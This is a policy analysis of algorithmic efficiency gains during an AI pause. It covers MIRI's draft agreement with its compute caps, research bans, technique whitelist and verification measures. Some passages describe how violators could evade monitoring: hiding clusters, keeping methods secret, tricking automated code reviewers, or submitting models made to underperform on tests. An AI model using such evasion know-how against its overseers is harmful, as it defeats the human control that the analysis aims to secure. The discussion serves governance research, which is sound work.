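The scale-dependent part of the trend would stop if hardware stood still. In the extreme case, with no new scale-dependent method for two years, only the other 12% of the 2.1x yearly gain would continue, and the algorithmic gain built up during the halt would be about 1.2x. This is probably too low, because the experiments left out better data and recent post-training. But it shows how a trend of several times a year could slow to very little during a halt. Larger training runs after the halt would then benefit from old methods that work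 better at scale as well as from new chips, and the multiplication above would leave out the gain from those old methods.

The measured rate also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues describe developers who keep building the same type of modern model, a Transformer divided into specialized parts called "experts", with more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with the older LSTM design, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer. For a pause, the relevant starting point is the best methods available when it begins. An average that goes back to 2012 can make future gains seem more certain than they are.

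### A yearly average hides large breakthroughs

Efficiency improves faster in some years than in others. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the Transformer alone brought a 7.2x gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. That gain equals almost two years of progress at the average rate they estimated.

If efficiency grew 2.8x a year on average over a decade, and one innovation provided a gain of 7.2x, the remaining improvements would average about 2.3x a year. A typical two-year halt in that decade would build up an overhang of about 5x, but one that included the breakthrough would build up about 39x. An estimate based on the average rate would be 8x or 9x, too high for the first case and far too low for the second. If such innovations arrive about once a decade, a two-year halt has slightly less than a one-in-five chance of including one, though a single example is a poor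 guide to how often they occur.

The size of the Transformer's contribution is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 2024 study as giving 60x for the change from LSTMs to Transformers, although its text gives 7.2x, and their own estimate is about 77x at 2017 compute levels. The figures may differ partly because the comparisons use different baselines and model sizes. If the breakthrough in the same imaginary decade were 60x, two years without it would bring only about 3.5x and two years with it about 210x, so larger breakthroughs make the average a less reliable guide to any particular pause.

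During a halt, researchers might also make a breakthrough without knowing it, because a method that greatly improves large models can look ordinary in small ones. The first unrestricted run might then not use it. Developers might discover its value months later, after several larger experiments, and the jump would come in two parts.

### From effective compute to dangerous capability

On the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so a 36-fold jump in effective compute does not make a model 36 times as capable or as dangerous. Their central estimate is that better methods add about 0.3 points a year when training compute is held constant. Two years of progress at this normal rate would add about 0.6 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The most capable models have improved by about 0.55 points a year from all causes,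 so the stored gain equals about 1.1 years of overall progress. This agrees with the calculation from compute growth, though both use the same 6x estimate.

The estimated capability gain varies less than the efficiency multiplier. The three Llama families imply yearly efficiency gains of 4x to 20x, but yearly capability gains of 0.26 to 0.40 points. Over a two-year halt, that is a jump of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points. Much of the spread in the efficiency estimates comes from converting capability into compute, because the conversion is very sensitive to k. The statistical uncertainty in the yearly capability gain is still wide, from about 0.1 to 0.5 points.

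Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with METR's time horizons and found a fairly close relationship. By their formula, a model that scores 0.6 points higher can complete tasks about nine times as long. Whether this is dangerous depends on the starting point and the kind of task. Going from tasks that take a person five minutes to tasks that take 45 might matter little, but going from a day's work to more than a week's could allow a model to carry out far more of a cyberattack by itself.

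A single scale can't show which abilities would improve. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predict, and several do worse on a test that involves recognizing places in images. Mertens and colleagues found a larger gain from shared methods on difficult mathematics (11x) than on MMLU-Pro (7.5x). They also found that models from the same company differed by more than 40x in compute efficiency. Developers who spent a pause collecting data on hacking or biology could produce a model that was unusually dangerous in that field, even if its effective compute on general benchmarks had hardly changed.

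Benchmark scores also depend on how much computation a model uses to answer. According to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, an early reasoning model might gain as much on some tests as it would from ten times the pretraining compute, but at a much higher cost per answer. That cost may put a dangerous ability out of reach for ordinary users but not for a government or a well-funded criminal group. If chips became cheaper during the pause, more people could afford the ability when the model came out.

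## Would restricting research prevent it?

If unused efficiency gains are the problem, governments could try to stop researchers from finding them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) set out a detailed plan for this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that MIRI published in November 2025 and has since revised. The agreement would start with the United States and China, and other countries would join later. It would cap training compute for new models at 10²⁴ FLOP, move nearly all AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research.

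Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". They still include the restrictions because developers under a compute cap could keep advancing through better algorithms.

### Three ways research could undo a cap

One worry is that steady gains in training efficiency would reduce the number of chips that inspectors can safely leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, so that number falls to a third each year. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At that rate, the limit would have to fall below a single chip within three years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

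By a rough calculation, this could matter in about four to ten years, depending on how fast efficiency improves. By their figures, 16 H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so they would need about 1,000 years to repeat a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, puts an H100's capacity at 3 to 10 times that of most consumer PC hardware. A home computer with a fifth of an H100's capacity would need about 80,000 years for the same run. If efficiency tripled every year, that computer could train an equally capable model in a year once about ten years had passed. If efficiency instead rose 16-fold every year, the median catch-up rate that Scher measured in 2025, it would reach that point in about four years.

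The calculation ignores home computers' limited memory and assumes that efficiency gains help small training runs as much as large ones. But it shows why research limits matter more in a long pause. If a ban slowed research to a tenth of its normal pace, the ten years would become a hundred. MIRI wants an agreement that could last for decades.

A sudden breakthrough is another worry. Scher and colleagues point to the Transformer, which produced roughly two years of progress at once. Officials could see a steady trend coming and adjust the rules, but a breakthrough might give them little warning. Scher and colleagues also think large gains remain possible, because people learn from far less data than current AI systems need.

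They also worry about methods other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks that current AI depends on. Such methods would probably use much less computing power, so chip controls might not stop them, and a ban limited to deep learning could push researchers towards them. The evidence for the three worries differs in strength. Researchers have measured steady efficiency gains many times, though with very different results. The case for sudden breakthroughs relies mainly on one example, the Transformer, and nobody has built a rival to current models without deep learning.

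### What counts as restricted research

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it takes.
- Methods for spreading training across many places outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute limits.
- Better ways to manufacture AI chips.
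- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on training methods adds to an algorithmic overhang, and research on chips adds to a hardware overhang. Methods for spreading out training don't necessarily make models more capable, but they would make breakout easier. The draft explicitly permits research on applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general abilities.

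Officials would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and open it to international review. Nobody could do prohibited research, and countries could not fund, teach, publish or host it. These rules would stop a company from splitting a banned project across countries and claiming that no part of it broke the law.

The draft does not specify which methods belong in each class. The Research Controls division of the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency, would decide and could later change the definitions. The division would have a representative from every member country. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the agency could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately. After thirty days, the change would need approval from the Executive Council, which would at first consist of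 the United States and China, each with a veto.

This process could be quick enough for a breakthrough that officials know about, but it would not help with one that its discoverers kept secret. Every laboratory would also learn from a public ban on a new method that the method probably works.

MIRI has narrowed the wording. An earlier version, Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It*, restricted any improvement to frontier methods that would make models more capable or AI development more efficient. It also covered all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. The newer version would affect fewer scientists and might be easier to negotiate, but it deals less well with steady progress, which can consist of many modest improvements. For example, ten gains of 12% each multiply to about 3x.

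In their commentary on the newer article, Scher and colleagues still write that the ban would have to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. The Research Controls division would have to resolve this inconsistency between the article and the commentary. If it strictly followed the article's narrower wording, much of the ordinary yearly progress could continue legally.

Training data would be especially hard to regulate. The draft counts data selection and generation among the methods for creating frontier models, and some researchers think better data accounts for most recent efficiency gains. But companies also have ordinary reasons to clean their data, so officials would have to decide when a cleaner dataset counts as a restricted invention.

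### How the whitelist would work

The draft also limits how developers can use a new method once someone has found it. Before a training run larger than 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that it used only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist.

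The whitelist is meant to limit these runs to methods known before the agreement, although the technical agency could add others. Suppose a company secretly finds a way to make training five times as efficient. Under a compute cap alone, it could use the method in its next permitted model and get five times the effective compute. Under the whitelist, inspectors who noticed an unfamiliar method in the code could block the run and would have evidence of banned research. The company could still use the method on unmonitored chips, but the discovery would lose most of its commercial value.

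However, the whitelist only stops developers from using gains, so it does not directly reduce an overhang. If inspectors enforced it perfectly while secret research continued at full speed, developers could use all the accumulated gains when the agreement ended. The whitelist reduces the overhang only if researchers stop looking for methods they can't use.

It also leaves out small training runs. Developers could start runs below 10²² FLOP without approval, and 16 H100s can perform that many operations in about a week. A run of this size could test a new method, at least on a small scale.

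### Who would break the ban and who would notice

In June 2026 Scher examined how governments could check compliance with a research ban, leaving open exactly what they should ban. He has three kinds of violator in mind:

- A government that runs a secret project, perhaps in data centres that inspectors don't know about.
- An established AI developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is very good at AI research but generally obeys the law.
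- Academics or small groups with few resources, some of whom might continue for ideological reasons.

He lists 28 candidate measures. Some prevent violations without directly detecting them, and several are not ready for use.

| Target | Measures | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, sting operations | Investigators may not know where to look |
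| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review of research plans | They miss organizations that stay hidden |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks of training runs for new methods, monitoring of AI use | They miss undeclared chips |
| Spread of AI systems and knowledge | 3 | Security for powerful models, algorithms and data | They delay secret projects but cannot show that none exist |

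Established developers would be the easiest to supervise because inspectors know where they are. Scher thinks automated checks would work best for these companies. An AI system could read a company's code and report suspected violations without showing trade secrets to human inspectors. Inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted all its code and had not tricked the reviewing system. Inspectors could also work at the company full-time, as US regulators have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

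Small groups would be harder to find, though some might reveal themselves by publishing results or organizing events. Most would make slow progress, but a group could move faster if it discovered a new approach to AI that works on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with common hardware might be enough for this, so the ban is weakest against methods that need little compute.

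Scher sees whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as the best hope against a secret government project. Governments could offer whistleblowers money, anonymity, and asylum for their families. A US programme for reporting financial crime, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The small number of relevant researchers would make restrictions easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical to frontier development. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable total once people elsewhere are included. Governments could interview many of them and notice if several well-known researchers left their jobs at the same time. But if a few hundred people can advance the frontier, a secret project would not need many staff.

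The United States or China could also block surprise inspections of its own laboratories. Under the draft, surprise inspections of suspected sites need consensus in the Executive Council, and the two countries would be its first members. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country no right to refuse such an inspection, although Scher notes that no country has ever demanded one.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then hid a weapons programme, Biopreparat, for two decades, according to *Restricting Dangerous Research*, an essay on past research controls. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. The convention had no inspections, so an AI agreement with strong verification might do better. But a project to find better training methods could be far smaller and would handle no dangerous materials, so it might be easier to hide.

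The essay also explains why nuclear secrecy is an imperfect model. Censors could recognize sensitive nuclear information, such as the critical mass of a bomb material, and anyone who obtained it still needed uranium or plutonium. By contrast, an improvement in AI training may look like ordinary software research, and many organizations already have suitable chips. The US government's attempt to control encryption is a closer parallel in this respect. Privacy activists printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts, and in 2000 the government lifted most export restrictions. A US publication ban could also face a free-speech challenge, because a federal court ruled in 1996 that source code is protected speech.

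### Research on clusters too small to find

Scher says he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, which by Peter Barnett's count was enough to develop about half of the innovations he studied. The draft would ban the research but let people own such a cluster without declaring it, because its limit is 16 H100s. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a 16-chip cluster could perform 10²³ FLOP, roughly the total compute behind the Chinchilla experiments, in about ten weeks.

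Chip monitoring would still make secret research less useful. Violators with small clusters would need a declared data centre to test their ideas in large models, and inspectors there could check their code for new methods. A government with a larger secret data centre could run those tests there instead, and Scher considers this the hardest case for verification.

AI systems that can do research would make the problem worse. Secret projects now need both chips and skilled people, who could reveal the project. If AI systems could do the work, chips and a copy of a capable model might be enough. Scher thinks AI companies are unlikely to keep their models safe from the most capable state hackers. He proposes that authorities monitor AI systems running on declared chips, but this would miss a copy running on undeclared ones. A ban that begins before AI can do most research would therefore be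 easier to enforce than one that begins later.

### A tenth of the effort and a tenth of the progress

Criminal penalties, social stigma and lost investment would discourage many people. Scher expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to about 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more optimistic in *Why a research ban?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations. They admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network. Yudkowsky and Soares want police and intelligence agencies to track down any such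 network.

Neither estimate comes from data, and they measure different things. But with 5,000 technical staff at leading companies, deterring 99.9% would leave five people, while 1–10% of the effort would equal the work of 50 to 500. The upper figure is about the size of the group that may be critical to frontier development today.

If restrictions reduced research effort, progress might fall by a smaller proportion. Researchers in a large field often pursue the same ideas, so removing half of the researchers usually prevents fewer than half of the discoveries. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, 10% of the effort would produce about 32% of the usual progress, and 1% would produce 10%.

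Progress would also depend on who continues the research. A government that recruited the best hundred researchers would lose much less progress than one that kept a random hundred. Secret groups could also use existing AI systems to write code and plan experiments, which would not show up in a count of researchers.

Secret groups would also repeat each other's failed experiments because they could not read each other's papers. They would have trouble hiring, and most would lack the chips for large tests. With these problems, 10% of the effort might produce less than 10% of the progress. Nobody has measured the net effect.

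The table shows the total efficiency gain that researchers would find if the normal rate were 3x a year.

| Pace of research | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9x | about 59,000x | about 3.5 billion x |
| 30% of normal | 1.9x | 27x | 729x |
| 10% of normal | 1.2x | 3x | 9x |

The largest figures show why a fixed compute cap without research limits would be unlikely to remain effective for two decades if progress stayed anywhere near its recent rate. They are not forecasts, since nobody should expect efficiency to triple every year for that long.

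In a two-year pause, a moderately effective ban would prevent most of the algorithmic jump, and it would hardly matter whether progress continued at 10% or 30% of its normal rate. Over twenty years, that difference would compound to a factor of 81 in algorithmic efficiency. Any one violator would probably have less than the total gain, since separate groups would each know only some of the discoveries.

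### The cost to alignment research

The main objection to a research ban is that it would also slow alignment research, wasting the time the pause was supposed to provide. Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that alignment and capabilities are "almost inseparable". One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. This made models better behaved and much more useful. Under a research ban, officials might treat the next method of this kind as a restricted capabilities improvement.

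*Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's proposals, raises the question of whether the publication ban would cover safety research that might also advance capabilities. It suggests that safety work could slow by orders of magnitude. Secrecy could also mean that an underground laboratory builds a powerful system without access to the latest safety research.

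A commenter under that post replied that governments would mostly need to classify work on architectures, algorithms and hardware, while other safety research could remain open. Researchers could do the more sensitive work inside a classified system, as scientists already do for military projects. In an online discussion of MIRI's draft, a critic argued that alignment research needs more than extra years, and that researchers also benefit from more capable AI assistants, plenty of compute, funding and talented colleagues. Another commenter replied that safety researchers who needed more compute could ask the governing body for it.

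Scher and colleagues accept that more capable AI might help, and that a plan to automate alignment research could work if developers were much more cautious than they are today. But they call relying on such a plan an "irresponsible gamble", because early systems might be unable to solve the problem and might not be trustworthy enough to try. They therefore prefer to give people more time with weaker systems.

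The draft would still allow much alignment research. People could study the inner workings of existing models, design tests for dangerous behaviour and try new training methods in small models. The technical agency could also authorize exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the compute cap.

But evaluating a model is different from training it to behave better. A new method for making models honest would be a new training technique, so developers could not use it in a run above 10²² FLOP until the agency added it to the whitelist, and either the United States or China could veto the addition. An exception for alignment training would help, but it would give companies a reason to describe capability research as alignment research.

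The objection is especially serious because Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once the alignment field has a record of success going back years. If the restrictions greatly slowed alignment research, they would also have to stay in place longer.

The earlier comparison of research time can include this cost. It used *r* for the relative value of alignment research on stronger models and *c* for the share of lost progress that developers recover immediately. Let *a* be the productivity of alignment research under the ban, relative to its productivity without one. A two-year pause then produces more valuable alignment research than no pause if *a* is greater than *c* × *r*.

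Without a research ban, a pause with *c* at 0.5 was worthwhile for any *r* below 2. If a ban reduces *c* to 0.1 but halves alignment productivity, the pause can be worthwhile for any *r* below 5. If alignment productivity instead falls by 90%, *r* would have to be below 1, so even a small advantage from studying stronger models would make the pause not worthwhile. By this measure, a research ban improves a pause only if it reduces the jump by a larger factor than it reduces alignment research.

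### Fewer shared gains and an unknown number of secret ones

A credible ban on research would probably reduce the efficiency gains that developers share. Companies would stop paying for most of the work, universities would stop teaching it, and researchers could not legally publish their results. When the pause ended, most developers would resume with roughly the methods they had when it began.

The remaining gains would be harder to measure. Outsiders can now estimate algorithmic progress from published models and papers. Under a ban, those sources would show little even if a secret project were doing well. The technical agency could test new models for unexplained improvements, but it would miss a better training method that a violator had kept unused or had used only in models the agency couldn't examine.

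Inspectors can confirm that a particular company followed the rules or that a particular building contains no illegal chips, but not that nobody anywhere has a better training method stored on a laptop. Governments that ban research would have good reason to expect a smaller jump, but they would still have to plan for one party knowing more than the others.

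## Would lowering the compute cap each year prevent it?

Governments that cannot fully stop researchers from finding better training methods could lower the compute cap to offset the gains. A cap that fell fast enough would keep newly trained models from improving during a pause. But it would do little to shrink the jump in capabilities when the pause ended, because researchers would still know the methods and developers would still have the chips to use them.

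### From a falling ceiling to adjustable thresholds

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 TIME article responding to the Future of Life Institute's letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs and a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. Governments would lower the ceiling over the coming years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He gave no starting figure or schedule.

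Yudkowsky also wrote that making superhuman AI safe could take at least thirty years. If efficiency tripled every year for that long, a ceiling that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP, which one H100 chip can perform in five millionths of a second. Efficiency is unlikely to improve that steadily, but a moratorium that long would clearly need other restrictions besides a falling ceiling.

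A draft treaty from later in 2023 would have banned AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulated those above 10²¹. Governments would have met at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, since the drafters expected dangerous AI to need less compute over time. An international agency could have adjusted both thresholds, or lifted the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The ban would also have covered the use of existing models above the threshold, including GPT-4. Taking the best models out of use would have made the jump in capabilities larger when the ban ended, because people would have been using weaker models until then.

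MIRI's 2025 draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, lets officials change the thresholds as needed, with no fixed schedule. It relies on a low starting cap and a research ban to keep efficiency gains from undermining it.

### Why MIRI's thresholds are so low

The MIRI draft has three limits on training and one on unmonitored chips.

| Limit | Level | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
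| Further training of a finished model | 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training without approval | 10²² FLOP | Developers must declare the run and accept monitoring |
| Chips outside monitored facilities | 16 H100s | Owners must move the cluster into a declared facility or have it monitored where it is |

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that its staff would prefer to limit dangerous capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Researchers can use scaling laws to forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but only if methods and data stay the same, and nobody can reliably infer from that forecast what dangerous abilities the model will have. MIRI therefore calls its cap a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP will not be enough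 to build superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins.

A run of that size costs around a million dollars and uses somewhat less compute than DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). MIRI did not consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, but it could not tell how much further developers could safely go.

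MIRI expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, and it also wanted to leave room for progress during that time. If efficiency tripled each year, a run at the cap would then be equivalent to a run of 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the earlier methods. Much of the safety margin between the cap and those two models could therefore disappear before the agreement took effect.

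The monitoring threshold, 10²² FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident. Scher and colleagues add that models trained with this much compute have so far seemed harmless.

The limit of 16 chips is a compromise between safety and enforcement. A 16-chip cluster would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that nobody could reliably monitor the 16-chip limit.

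Even so, Scher and colleagues think the limit might have to fall to eight H100s. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that number in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, from If Anyone Builds It. They argue that the burden on the public would be small, since nine H100s cost at least $270,000.

### How fast the cap would have to fall

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for a numerical cap. But that treaty limited the power of the explosion itself, regardless of the bomb's design. A compute cap limits the FLOPs used to train a model, so better methods can still produce a more capable model under the same cap.

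To hold the capability of new models constant, regulators would have to lower the cap as fast as efficiency rises. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years

cap = 10²⁴ / gᵗ

The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate. If efficiency tripled each year, the cap would fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years, and 16 H100s could reach it in 81 days instead of 730. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later.

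| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after one year | Cap after two years | Time until the cap reaches 10²² FLOP | Time until 16 chips become one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 1.7 years | 1 year |

The 16x rate is probably too high for estimating the jump at the frontier, but it may be the right rate for lowering the cap. A falling cap has to stop developers from matching a fixed level of capability, and catch-up progress measures how quickly the compute needed to do that falls. The rate should include gains from distillation, since people could still use the stronger models from before the pause to train new ones.

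However, permitted runs would get smaller as the cap fell, and many past methods help less in small runs. In a reconstruction that Tadepalli cites, the gains that do not depend on scale were only about 9% a year between 2012 and 2023. If the cap fell at that rate, it would take about fifty years to reach 10²² FLOP. The 9% figure is probably too low, because other measures of progress are much higher and a lasting cap would encourage research into small models. Regulators would still need to measure efficiency gains in runs of the size they permit, because a rate measured on frontier models could lead them to lower the cap far too quickly.

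### A lower cap leaves more gains unused

Lowering the compute cap each year would not prevent an algorithmic overhang. It would prevent a different problem, erosion of the cap, which happens when better methods let developers train more capable models without exceeding it. This is an inference from the definitions, not a published finding.

The table compares a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with one that falls to a third of its previous level each year. It assumes that efficiency triples every year under both, that the largest run before the pause used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the supply of chips stays constant. People can keep using the old models but cannot improve them.

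| Length of pause | Effective compute of new models, fixed cap | Effective compute of new models, falling cap | Jump after the fixed cap | Jump after the falling cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 9x | 9x |
| 4 years | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 81x | 81x |
| 6 years | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 500x | 729x |
| 8 years | 6.6 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ | 500x | about 6,600x |

The jump is the same under both caps for about 5.7 years, until new models under the fixed cap overtake the old frontier. The falling cap prevents new models from catching up, so the gap between the runs governments permit and the runs the chips could support keeps widening. After eight years, the jump under the falling cap is about thirteen times as large as under the fixed cap.

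If the cap starts at the size of today's largest run and regulators lower it no faster than efficiency rises, the jump at the end of the pause equals the factor by which they have lowered it. For example, if efficiency rises ninefold over two years and regulators lower the cap ninefold, the effective compute of new models stays the same during the pause and the jump is 9x. If they lower the cap only threefold, effective compute triples during the pause and the jump is 3x. The total gain is ninefold in both cases, and regulators can choose only how much of it arrives during the pause and how much at the end.

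A falling cap could reduce the total overhang indirectly by making experiments too small to be useful, but that would take a long time. If the cap started at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell to a third of its previous level each year, it would take more than nine years to reach the 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP used in the original Transformer experiments. Even a cap near zero would allow some research, since a quarter of the innovations covered in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* needed negligible FLOP.

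A research ban would work better alongside an adjustable cap. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress from 3x a year to about 1.12x, a tenth of the rate on a logarithmic scale, regulators would need to lower the cap by only about 10% a year, and the cap would take roughly 42 years to reach 10²² FLOP. The overhang would also grow much more slowly. Without such a ban, a falling cap makes the most sense for people who, like Yudkowsky, want an indefinite pause, because they worry more about what developers train during the pause than about how it ends.

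### How regulators would measure efficiency

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that any threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. The mechanism would need a measure of algorithmic progress, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed test score or the best score developers achieve with a fixed amount of compute. Ho and colleagues used both measures to check their estimates against individual models.

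A commenter on the LessWrong post *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* suggested measuring algorithmic progress the way economists measure inflation, with a basket of benchmarks that changes as people use AI for new tasks. Regulators would limit training compute directly and adjust the limit based on the basket's results. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that would also rely on tests, and they recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

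The margin would have to be large because the rate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain. For image classification, an older field with simpler tests, Tadepalli cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. To offset four years of progress, a cap would have to fall by a factor of about 4 at the slow end of that interval and about 4,000 at the fast end. Prices are also a poor guide. The price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the test, but part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, changes in what companies charge, and extra training that makes models cheaper to run.

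Companies would also have reasons to distort the measurements. A developer that wanted to keep the cap high could hide an efficient method or submit a model deliberately made to do badly on the tests.

Under MIRI's plan, the technical agency might also see little of the algorithmic progress that continues despite the research ban, and so leave the cap too high. Scher and colleagues hope that monitoring runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would help the agency keep up with this progress, but the whitelist keeps new methods out of those runs.

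### Late changes and sudden gains

Even with perfect measurements, a cap revised once a year would lag behind algorithmic progress. Just before each revision, a run at the cap would have three times the intended effective compute if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or 16 times at the median catch-up rate. Regulators could set each year's cap at the level they expected to need by the end of the year, but developers would then have weaker models than intended for most of the year.

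The emergency procedure in MIRI's draft also covers the thresholds, so a lowered cap would go back up after thirty days if the United States and China disagreed. An agreement could instead lower the cap automatically each year unless both governments voted to stop. That would make a veto less dangerous, but it would lock in the negotiators' chosen rate, and an error in that rate would compound.

An algorithmic breakthrough could outpace any schedule for lowering the cap. Regulators who wanted to hold models at the 10²⁴ FLOP level would have to set the cap about 22 times lower, at 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, to allow for both another gain as large as the Transformer's 7.2x and a year's delay at 3x annual progress.

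Regulators could lower the cap after a breakthrough, but they could not undo the training developers had already done. Peter Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments might never be able to prove to one another that they had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive. If the cap is too high for a few months, the models developers train in that time may remain in use for the rest of the pause.

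A lower cap on new models would also leave older ones in circulation. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released many of them openly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, and that a finished model can become more capable if it uses more computation to answer. MIRI's separate limit on further training addresses part of this problem, but regulators would have to lower that limit too as post-training became more efficient, and no limit on training would stop users from running an old model for longer on each answer.

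### When the limits reach ordinary computers

The falling limit on unmonitored chips would soon affect many people outside AI companies. If the limit fell by a factor of three each year, it would cover a home computer with a fifth of an H100's capacity after about four years. The previous section's estimate of ten years was for a home computer that could repeat a frontier run in a year. The chip limit would cover home computers sooner because it is meant to prevent much smaller runs, the kind that take 10²⁴ FLOP today.

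The monitoring threshold would become a problem at about the same time. If it also fell to a third of its value each year, it would drop from 10²² to 10²⁰ FLOP in 4.2 years, and a home computer of that kind could perform 10²⁰ FLOP in about six days. Under MIRI's rules, somebody training a small language model at home would then need the same approval as an AI company and would have to have American and Chinese inspectors on the premises.

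The technical agency could exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars. These exemptions would help companies with narrow applications, but not students or hobbyists who train small general-purpose models. Inspectors would also have to search for single chips, even though they already could not reliably find clusters of 16.

Regulators would probably stop lowering the limits long before this point, and algorithmic progress would then start to weaken the cap again. Barnett thinks compute controls would probably become infeasible if algorithmic progress continued until one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He expects governments to need at least some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

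## How a pause ends: staged lifting, withdrawal and breakout

Efficiency gains that accumulate during a pause cause a sudden jump in capability only if someone uses most of them in one large training run soon after the limits stop applying. If developers adopt them over several years, capability rises more gradually. Governments have some control over the pace of adoption when they end a pause by agreement, but much less when one party withdraws or cheats.

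### Endings that governments agree on

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when governments should lift a compute cap like the one in MIRI's draft. He distinguishes relaxation conditions, for raising the cap, from termination conditions, for ending the agreement. The difference is one of degree, because a high enough cap restricts nobody. Finke envisions a series of gradual increases.

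Existing treaties offer few models for lifting a pause. Finke reviewed eight agreements on weapons and the environment, and none included criteria that would end the agreement once its members had met them. The agreements mainly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

The simplest condition for relaxing a pause is a fixed date, followed by a vote on whether to extend it. Nobody can dispute that the date has arrived, but its arrival doesn't show that AI has become safer. Developers confident that the agreement will lapse can spend the preceding months preparing. Finke thinks governments might have to tighten the limits to cover this preparation, which would make the limits harder to enforce. Better training methods need so little preparation that a large run using them could start on the first legal day.

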